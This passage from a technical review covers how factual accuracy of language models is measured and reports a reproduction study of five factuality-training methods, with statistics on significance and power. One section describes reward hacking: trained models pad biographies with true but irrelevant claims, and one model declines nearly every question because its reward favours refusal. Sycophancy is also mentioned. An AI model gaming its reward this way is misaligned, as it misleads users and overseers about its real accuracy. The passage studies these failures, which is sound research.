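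Researchers need a rule for scoring answers that make no checkable claims. Suppose a method gives such answers on half the prompts and has a precision of 0.80 on the rest. Its average is 0.40 if the answers without claims count as zero and 0.80 if the researchers leave them out. Neither convention is wrong, but a reader can't interpret the average without knowing which one was used and how many answers had no claims.

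### Answers based on a source text

For summaries and answers about a document, the evidence is already in the prompt, so the checker doesn't need to search for it. The usual automatic tool is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the second follows from the first. Vectara's HHEM, for example, scores how well a source supports a summary from 0 to 1. Researchers choose a cut-off, often 0.5, to turn the score into a pass or a fail. A statement that the source doesn't mention should fail even if it is true, so the model that corrected the Eiffel Tower article would fail.

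Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, and both distort a comparison. Let r be the true share of unsupported answers, h the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$m = hr + f(1 - r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{m - f}{h - f}.$$

Suppose the classifier catches 70% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the true rates of unsupported answers are 5% for one method and 10% for another, the measured rates are 13% and 16%. The first method looks much worse than it is, and the second method's rate appears less than a quarter higher than the first's, when it is actually double. The second formula recovers the true rates, but only if h and f are known for the answers in question. A classifier's published error rates come from other texts, often news articles and older models' summaries.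 Labelling a few hundred of the study's own answers by hand gives better estimates.

These errors can also favour methods that produce shorter answers. If a classifier checks each sentence separately and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones, an answer with no errors has a 9% chance of at least one false alarm if it has three sentences, and a 26% chance if it has ten. If one flagged sentence fails the whole answer, DPO would be at a disadvantage in a study like that of Janiak and colleagues, where it produced the longest answers. Also reporting the share of flagged sentences avoids this problem.

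Newer grounding benchmarks tend to use LLM judges instead of small classifiers, partly because the sources are longer. Google's FACTS Grounding, which Haas and colleagues cite as an example of this kind of test, first rejects responses that don't address the user's request, so a model can't pass by saying something safe but useless. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and its other benchmark descriptions. Each document is checked against the task's sources, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This suits law, where one invented citation can ruin a document, but an all-or-nothing score needs many tasks to detect a small difference between methods.

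### Answers to reworded questions

A paraphrase test asks the same question in several ways and checks whether the answers agree. Pres and colleagues express the idea as a rule about pairs: whenever two prompts mean the same thing, the two answers should too. A simple score is the share of pairs that agree. If m wordings produce several different answers, and n_j of them produce answer j, the agreement is

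$$\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j - 1)}{m(m - 1)}.$$

The model that produced 1889 four times and 1887 once has an agreement of 12/20, or 0.60, because the answer 1887 differs from each of the other four.

Some disagreement comes from random sampling rather than wording. To separate the two, researchers can also ask the original question five times and subtract the disagreement among those answers from the disagreement across rewordings. The rewordings need checking by hand because a small change can make a question ambiguous, and then two different answers may both be right. The answers rarely show that this has happened. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 5.7% of the answers to questions with missing context mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

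The same approach extends to questions that are related but not identical. Pres and colleagues point out that if two statements contradict each other, a model shouldn't accept both. A model that dates the tower's opening to 1889 should also answer no when asked whether it opened in the twentieth century. Another variation adds the user's opinion to the prompt ("I'm fairly sure it was 1887"). This tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Preference training can encourage sycophancy because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

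A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that answers "1887" to every question about every building is perfectly consistent, and one that has learned a popular myth will repeat it however the question is phrased. Kalai and colleagues (2026) provide relevant numbers from an experiment with a different purpose. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice, then judge whether their own two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer was kept; otherwise, the model declined to answer. The error rates here follow from the models' accuracy scores with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

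| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But 9% to 20% of all questions still got a wrong answer that the model had judged consistent with its second attempt. More than a third of the answers that passed Claude Opus 4.5's check were wrong. Both attempts used the same wording of the question, so a paraphrase test might catch more errors, though not those that come from a firmly learned falsehood. Accuracy fell for all four models, which illustrates the incentive problem, since using this check would lower a model's score on a leaderboard based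 on accuracy.

Repeating a question more times gives a finer measure of consistency. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. Agreement among answers is therefore a rough measure of confidence. A comparison of methods should report agreement alongside accuracy and sort the questions into consistently right, consistently wrong, consistently declined and mixed. Otherwise, a method that makes the model decline every question will appear to improve consistency.

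### Which benchmarks are still useful in late 2026

Benchmarks of short factual questions quickly become too easy for leading models, as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had by 2024. In September 2025, SimpleQA Verified was still hard for models without tools, the best of which scored 55.6. Models with web search had nearly perfect scores, so the benchmark measures what a model knows only when search is switched off.

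AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult questions about fields such as law, health and software, has changed even faster. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November of that year, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 still scored 67 on the harder set, with 79% of answers right. The test still separates leading models, but may not for long. Only some of its questions are public, but this matters little for outside researchers because the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991).

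The "hallucination rate" on the same page is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, but doesn't measure how often that happens. A model that answered 990 questions correctly and 10 wrongly would have a rate of 100%. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves 9% unanswered or partly answered, which makes its rate about 57%. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the list, probably because it declines most questions.

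Most comparisons of alignment methods use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, for which SimpleQA is too hard. Llama 3.1 8B answers only about 3% of its questions correctly before further training. With so few right answers, the benchmark can show whether a method makes the model guess more, but hardly whether it affects what the model knows. Older tests such as TruthfulQA, on which Qwen2.5-14B scored about 50%, can be more informative at this size because the score has room to rise or fall.

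A sensible first step is to run the starting model on a few hundred questions from each candidate benchmark and keep the benchmarks on which it answers roughly 20% to 80% correctly. The score depends partly on how common the facts are. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretrained models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear many times in the training text, such as capital cities, but can't avoid mistakes about facts that appear only once, such as an ordinary person's birthday. A mixture of common and obscure facts therefore tests both whether a method damages knowledge and whether it teaches the model when to decline to answer.

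### What to report

| Test | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| Short answers | Numbers correct, incorrect and not attempted; scores under at least two penalties; whether the prompt stated the penalty |
| Long answers | Supported and unsupported claims per answer; number of answers with no claims; K; scores with and without a relevance check |
| Answers based on a source | The classifier or judge and its cut-off; answer length; error rates on hand-labelled answers |
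| Reworded questions | Number of wordings; agreement; shares consistently right, wrong and declined |

The three counts for short answers are more useful than any single score because readers can calculate the scores from them. For every automatic test, the report should also give the judge's exact version and prompt. Companies update and retire the models behind their services, and a new judge can shift every score, so researchers should grade all the methods in a study with the same version, if possible in the same week. The report should also give the source and date of any searches, and saving the retrieved pages lets others check the verdicts.

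Finally, people should check a sample of the verifier's verdicts. Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label the same claims without seeing the automatic labels. Half were claims the system had accepted, and half were claims it had rejected. An even split gives a good estimate of both kinds of error, but the results then need reweighting by the shares of all claims that the verifier accepts and rejects. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of a method's claims, and is right about 95% of those it accepts and 60% of those it rejects. Its accuracy is 77.5% on the balanced sample but 88% over all the claims. The method's true precision is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84, not the reported 0.80. The sample should include claims from every method, because a verifier that is too strict with one method's style of writing can create a 4-point difference between equally accurate methods.

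## A worked case: five factuality-training methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues have come closest so far to a fair comparison of alignment methods on factual accuracy. They took five methods meant to make models more truthful and tried to reproduce each paper's results. Then they trained the same model with each method and ran the same tests on all five versions. No version clearly beat the starting model. However, some methods got much less training than in the original papers, so the result is weaker evidence about those methods.

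### What the five papers claimed

**FLAME** starts from the idea that a model shouldn't train on facts it doesn't know. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies from memory and with outside sources. The biographies written with sources were more accurate, scoring 55.4 on FActScore against 39.1. But SFT on them produced a less accurate model than SFT on the biographies written from memory (35.7 against 37.9), probably because it taught the model to state things it didn't know.

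FLAME therefore uses the pretrained model's own answers as SFT targets for factual prompts, and human answers for the rest. Its DPO stage uses the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness, plus pairs ranked by the share of supported claims. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for standard SFT and DPO. It also won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the standard model, so the extra accuracy did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

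**FactAlign** (Huang and Chen, 2024) applies KTO to whole answers and to single sentences. This is possible because KTO needs only examples marked good or bad, and a program can mark each sentence by checking its claims. An answer is marked good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence is marked good if evidence supports every claim in it. The model writes new answers for each of three training rounds, and the training data also include UltraFeedback. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5 for Gemma 2B and from 80.0 to 87.3 for Llama 3 8B. Most of Gemma's gain came from an increase in claims per answer from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

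**KnowRL** (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason at length before answering, using a short SFT stage followed by GRPO. The model earns 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus partial credit for a wrong answer if Wikipedia supports the facts in its reasoning. For a 7B DeepSeek model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 1.9% to 4.6%. In another set of results, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. By those percentages, the model answered 5 of 300 questions correctly both before and after training.

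**FactGRPO** is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J,$$

where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main model used a λ of 0 and a μ of 0.1. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and the trained model won 54.4% of comparisons with the original.

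In **FAITH**, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell the model how well it knows each topic. They sample six answers to each training question. They count the model as having the knowledge if at least one answer is right, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. They then add the resulting label to the prompt in words. After SFT and PPO, a second model looks up Wikipedia passages and corrects the answers.

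With Llama 3 8B, FAITH averaged 74.3% precision on three question sets. Precision here means the share of questions answered correctly among those the model is judged to know. Plain SFT got 61.5%, but FAITH's own SFT stage, with the labels in the prompt, reached 72.3%. PPO and retrieval together added only 2 percentage points.

The reward may be one reason. It adds a bonus of between −2 and +2 to the correctness score, but the bonus depends only on the question's label. Every answer to a given question gets the same bonus, so the bonus can't train the model to give one answer rather than another. Nor can it train the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly, which is one of the method's aims.

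### Reproducing each method in its own set-up

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography FActScore, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME: AlpacaEval win rate over standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100, released Llama 3 8B model | 80.0 → 87.3 | 41.4 → 44.1 |
| FactAlign: F1@100, Gemma 2B trained again | 61.7 → 86.5 | 42.8 → 40.1 |
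| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: Alpaca-Fact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH: average precision gain from PPO | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FLAME scored 54.2 in the reproduction, up from the published 47.9, but the standard model improved more, so FLAME's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Plain SFT with no preference training scored 53.9, so FLAME mostly avoided the accuracy loss that standard DPO caused and added little accuracy of its own. The reproduction did not support the claim about helpfulness at all. However, Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that Lin and colleagues never released and a judge that OpenAI had retired, so they can't say what caused the lower win rate.

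The released FactAlign model passed the best-controlled test of the five. The model and its starting model answered the same 190 prompts, and the same judge scored both in one session. FactAlign scored 2.7 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2. It made about as many claims as its starting model, with 19% fewer unsupported and 6% more supported, so the gain didn't come from writing more. The published gain was 7.3 points, but absolute scores in the two evaluations differ so much that the gains aren't on the same scale. Part of the difference in scores comes from a new version of the test prompts, which shifted them by about 19 points.

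Training Gemma 2B again made it worse, but this run left out the general data, UltraFeedback. Huang and Chen had already reported that without general data, F1@100 falls to 61.3, slightly below where it started. The new run is consistent with that result but doesn't test the full method.

KnowRL's published gain also reappeared, but only because the score ignores refusals. The released model declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% before training. It answered nine of 449 attempted questions correctly before training and two of 35 afterward, so its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though it gave fewer correct answers.

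Four runs that trained KnowRL from scratch ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. They either skipped the first SFT stage or used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's. A fifth run, which included the SFT stage and used the paper's learning rate, declined only about 0.2%. Running the released code unchanged would probably produce a model that declines nearly every question.

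The FactGRPO run was too limited to be a real test of the method. It had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and updated a small LoRA adapter instead of all the model's weights. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues predicted before testing that the gain would fall far short of the published one.

The short run can't explain the whole gap, though. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the SFT stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%, before any reinforcement learning. In the new study, SFT on the same 3,000 released examples left precision almost unchanged, at 35.3% against 35.1%. The untrained model's score also differs by about ten points between the two studies, so the prompts or the scoring must differ too. The λ of 0 in the released code is not the cause, because the original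 paper's main model also used 0, although Amatya and colleagues list it as a departure from that paper.

The reproduction of FAITH left out the retrieval stage and ran PPO for about a fifth of a pass over the data. PPO improved results on two of the four question sets, made no difference on one and slightly worsened results on the other. The model almost never declined a question, even though FAITH's labels marked 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown. This isn't surprising, since FAITH's SFT targets are never refusals.

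### One model, four test sets

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method's own data and settings, using LoRA for the alignment stage. They tested short answers on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The results are percentages of all questions, and the "wrong" columns are derived from the other two.

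| Method | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 10.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 10.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 80.1 | 2.9 |

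FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL hardly changed the model. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25. FAITH gave many more wrong answers than the untrained model, while FactGRPO declined to answer more often and gave fewer wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −p, FactGRPO scores higher than the untrained model on TruthfulQA when p is above about 2.5. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO declined less often, giving 38 points more wrong answers and 1.8 points more right ones. Its answers there were almost five times as long as the untrained model's.

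The long-answer tests used 495 biographies and 253 factual prompts from AlpacaEval (Alpaca-Fact). VeriScore extracted the claims and checked each against ten web search results. The "relevant" columns count a supported claim only if a language model also classified it as relevant to the prompt. F1 uses a K of 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact. All scores except the number of claims are percentages.

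| Method | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 | Alpaca-Fact precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
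| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

The study used paired tests with Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Only two improvements over the untrained model were significant, both on biographies. FactGRPO raised relevant F1 by 1.7 points. FAITH raised relevant precision, but this means little because its answers averaged 0.6 claims. KnowRL was significantly worse than the untrained model on biographies, losing 7 points of precision.

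Amatya and colleagues also tested four of the models after the SFT stage alone. At that point, the FactGRPO model already scored only 23.6% on TruthfulQA, and the FAITH model 16.5%. The large losses therefore came from the SFT stages, not the rewards. The alignment stage that followed changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer scores by less than 3, and none of these differences was significant.

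This also weakens one of the study's conclusions, that the choice between on-policy and offline training matters less than the reward. FLAME and FactAlign train offline and the other three train on-policy, and neither group did better than the untrained model. But if the alignment stage had almost no effect in any of the five methods, the experiment can't show which kind of training works better. The groups also differ in their data, rewards and SFT stages.

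### How a model could exploit the rewards

FactGRPO's main reward term, S/(T+1), is close to precision, but the extra 1 makes it rise with length when precision stays the same. An answer with 2 supported claims out of 4 gets 2/5, or 0.40, while an answer with 10 out of 20 gets 10/21, or 0.48. Adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being supported is higher than the current reward. For the answer with 2 out of 4, adding a claim that is 45% likely to be supported would lower expected precision but raise expected reward.

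This incentive shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Going from 10 out of 20 to 20 out of 40 adds only 0.01, and the model's biographies already had about 25 claims, so the formula's bias toward length doesn't matter much for answers of this size.

True but irrelevant claims are a more serious weakness. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model responded that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 on the main reward term, while an attempt at a real biography with a third of its claims supported would score about 0.3. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, far too little to close the gap.

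*Learning to Reason for Factuality* had warned about the same problem, citing a model that filled a lawyer's biography with facts about immigration law. Its experiments suggest that the relevance term helps when training runs to the end. Without the term, precision rose to 69.7%, but the win rate against the starting model fell to 43.5%. With it, precision was 68.1% and the win rate was 54.4%. Amatya and colleagues found no benefit from the term, but they compared two short runs in which the reward hardly changed.

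They describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking and report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain them. Every method that wrote long answers had such claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies, so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its count of supported claims by 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, its drop was slightly larger than the untrained model's, at 4.4 compared with 4.0. The reward clearly can be exploited in this way, but there is little sign that this short training run taught the model to do it.

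KnowRL's refusals are a clearer case. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, before any partial credit for its reasoning, while declining earns 1. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is above two-thirds. On SimpleQA, the 7B model was right about 2% of the time, so declining nearly everything is the best policy under this reward. Whether that counts as exploiting the reward depends on what the designers wanted. When Ren and colleagues instead gave declining a penalty of 1, wrong answers rose back to 78.7%.

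FAITH's one-word answers come mainly from its SFT data, which consist of short reference answers to quiz questions. The average biography fell from 274 words to 3 after SFT and stayed at that length after PPO. The labelling rule may also contribute, because it accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer, so a fragment can get credit. Amatya and colleagues argue that long answers are within FAITH's scope because its title and aims are general, but Dong and colleagues define FAITH's task as producing short answers to factual questions. The biographies show that FAITH shouldn't be used for general writing, but they aren't evidence against its results on quiz questions.

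Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting some rewards for length. Training with FLAME slightly lowered the FLAME reward, and training with KnowRL left the KnowRL reward unchanged. If training doesn't raise a method's reward, we can't judge from the test results whether that reward is a good one.

### How much the measurement moved the scores

Many choices in the scoring changed the results by more than the choice of method did:

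- **Relevance.** Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, for the methods that wrote long answers.
- **Evidence.** Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web cut the untrained model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%. The articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web pages supported.
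- **K.** The untrained model's F1 on the same biographies was 0.44 with a K of 5 and 0.33 with a K of 29.
- **Judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%.
- **Answers with no claims.** FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 10.1% if these answers count as zero and 78.1% if they are left out.

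A shift that affects every method equally does not change how they compare. Changing the judge mostly shifted scores in this way, and FactGRPO and FAITH still had large losses on TruthfulQA. Changing K also left the order of the methods almost the same, but FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared with K values of 23 and 21 instead of 20 and 19.

The evidence source matters more, because it changed the ranking. FactGRPO's biography precision was slightly below the untrained model's when claims were checked with web search, but significantly above it when they were checked with Wikipedia. The finding that no method beat the untrained model therefore depends partly on the use of web search, and Wikipedia would also have been a reasonable choice.

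The scoring also gives different results when repeated. Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In the FactAlign reproduction, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart, more than half the released model's gain.

Both people who checked the automatic labels judged that 24 of the 300 sampled claims were not claims. Where the two agreed on a label, it matched VeriScore's for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision throughout. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, its true precision would be about 57%, not the measured 35%. The relevance filter was also too strict, since 45% of the claims it removed were relevant. Fifty claims per model are too few to show whether VeriScore underestimates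 precision more for some methods than for others.

### What the null result says about the published methods

Someone who trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one of these recipes, using a LoRA adapter and a modest budget, and expects a more truthful model will probably be disappointed. The benchmark is a fairly good guide to what to expect in practice because training all five methods took about 140 GPU-hours, the scale at which many people would try them.

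The result is much weaker evidence about the methods as published. Each method had one training run, so we don't know how much the scores would vary with a different seed. The tests could also miss a gain of a couple of points, because each TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.7 points before pairing. They would easily have detected FactGRPO's published gains of around 20 points. Those gains did not appear with the shorter training, the LoRA adapter and the other changes, but we can't tell which of these changes mattered.

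FLAME's main idea is to train a model on its own answers, but in the common benchmark the SFT answers came from Llama 2 70B and from people. Lin and colleagues had found that training on text from a better-informed source can make a model less accurate, so this substitution may have removed the method's intended benefit.

The starting model also matters. Lin et al. and Dong et al. began with pretrained models and compared their methods with ordinary SFT or DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has already been through Meta's alignment training, so a method could be better than ordinary SFT and still add nothing to a model like that. This can't explain FactGRPO's result, because the original paper used the same starting model.

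Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five research teams about differences between the papers and the released code, and only the FAITH team had replied by publication. Some of the differences may have simple explanations.

Of the five methods, FactAlign has the best support, since its released model made fewer unsupported claims in a paired test, although the new training runs did not show the same benefit. KnowRL's published score went up without the model getting more questions right, which the original paper's own percentages show even without the reproduction. FLAME did better than standard DPO on biographies in both studies, but its claim to keep the model equally helpful is now in doubt. FAITH's reinforcement learning added about a point in its own paper and less in the reproduction. FactGRPO made the largest claim and had the weakest test, so a full-length run of it with several seeds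 would be the most useful next experiment.

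## Testing whether differences are real and combining datasets

FactGRPO's one significant gain in the common benchmark came from a single training run, one set of prompts and one judge. A different seed, set of prompts or judge could have changed the result. Repeating a study with only one of these changed measures only part of this variation.

| Source of chance | What measures it | What reduces it |
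|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are in the test | The spread of scores from prompt to prompt | More prompts |
| Which answer the model happens to generate | Several answers to each prompt | Averaging those answers |
| Which seed trained the model | Several training runs per method | More runs |
| Judge's random errors | Repeated verdicts on the same answers | Averaging the verdicts, more prompts |
| Judge's consistent errors | Human labels on a sample of every method's answers | A better judge or a correction |

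### Prompts and paired tests

A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 50% win rate and 200 prompts, that is 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on each side. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on each side takes about 2,400 prompts, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 9,600.

Rerunning the same test can't reveal the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of about 5 questions.

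Whether that matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. Researchers who study alignment methods nearly always want to draw conclusions about untested prompts, so they need the wider interval.

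The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Five rewordings of one question are not independent either, nor are the 27 claims in one biography. The remedy is to treat each question or biography as one unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases.

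When two methods answer the same prompts, researchers should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose methods A and B each answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 400, only A is right on 60, and only B is right on 40, so A scores 56% and B scores 54%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2.2 points and a p-value of 0.37.

McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, leaves out the 900 questions on which the methods had the same result. Its p-value is the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, which is about 0.057. A common shortcut calculates (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4, which gives a p-value of 0.046, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers should choose the version before they see the results, and readers shouldn't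 make much of the difference between 0.046 and 0.057.

The paired bootstrap serves the same purpose for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both methods' scores for each question drawn. It calculates the difference between the methods, then repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of those differences, about 0 to 4 points in this example. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula works as well. It is more useful for scores such as a length-controlled win rate, which have no such formula.

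A head-to-head win rate between two methods is already a paired comparison. But if a judge compares each method's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, as on AlpacaEval 2, researchers still have to match the two methods' results prompt by prompt.

### Planning how many prompts to use

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about

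$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where δ is the difference and v is the variance of the per-prompt difference between the methods. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, v is roughly the share of questions on which exactly one method is right. That share was 10% in the example above, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,960 questions. With 1,000, the researchers had only about an even chance.

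Part of v comes from the randomness of each answer, and generating more answers reduces that part. Miller splits the variance as

$$v = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K},$$

where K is the number of answers per question, ω² is the variance of the difference between the methods' average scores on each question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much repeated answers to the same question vary. Suppose each method's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between methods. Then ω² is 1/12 and the other two are 1/6 each. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,630 questions with one answer each, but only 1,020 with ten answers each. With no randomness in the answers it would take 727. (Miller gives 969 for that last case, because the paper puts ω² at 1/9, which doesn't follow from its own assumptions.)

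Wang shows the same effect on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. With unpaired scores and one answer per problem, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also describes a training experiment tested on 500 software tasks, where the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

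Collecting more answers to each question helps only when a model's results vary on the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between attempts on the fallacy questions, so repeated answers would help more there. On the table questions, scores varied more from question to question, so adding questions would help more. Lowering the temperature is a bad way to reduce the noise because it changes the model under test and, as Miller shows, can increase the variation between questions.

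Official guidance has begun to cover this kind of planning. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items and checking automatic grades against human ones. It doesn't cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, opened for comment in January 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. These documents are mainly about testing finished models, so researchers comparing alignment methods have to plan their repeated training runs separately.

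### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

A paired test on prompts can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that the method used to train it is better, because the same method with a different seed would have produced a different checkpoint. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, more of those pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, although on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fewer did.

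Randomness in generating answers affects each question separately, so it averages out over a long test, but a training seed changes the whole model. If an unlucky run makes the model slightly worse at arithmetic in general, testing on another 10,000 problems will only measure that model's accuracy more precisely.

The runs that Li repeated after fixing the seed bug give a rough check of this. If a seed affected each of GSM8K's 1,319 questions independently, scores near 50% would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points between runs. The standard deviation was about 1.8 points for KTO and SimPO, which suggests that some of the seed's effect is shared across questions. It was 0.6 points for DPO and 0.2 for IPO. With only three runs of each, these estimates are imprecise.

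The standard error of the difference between two methods is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{v}{N}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, S is the number of runs per method and N is the number of prompts. The table assumes a σ of 1.5 points and methods that disagree on 30% of prompts. The results are in points, and slightly too high for three or five runs, because averaging runs also removes some of the variation in v.

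| Runs per method | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

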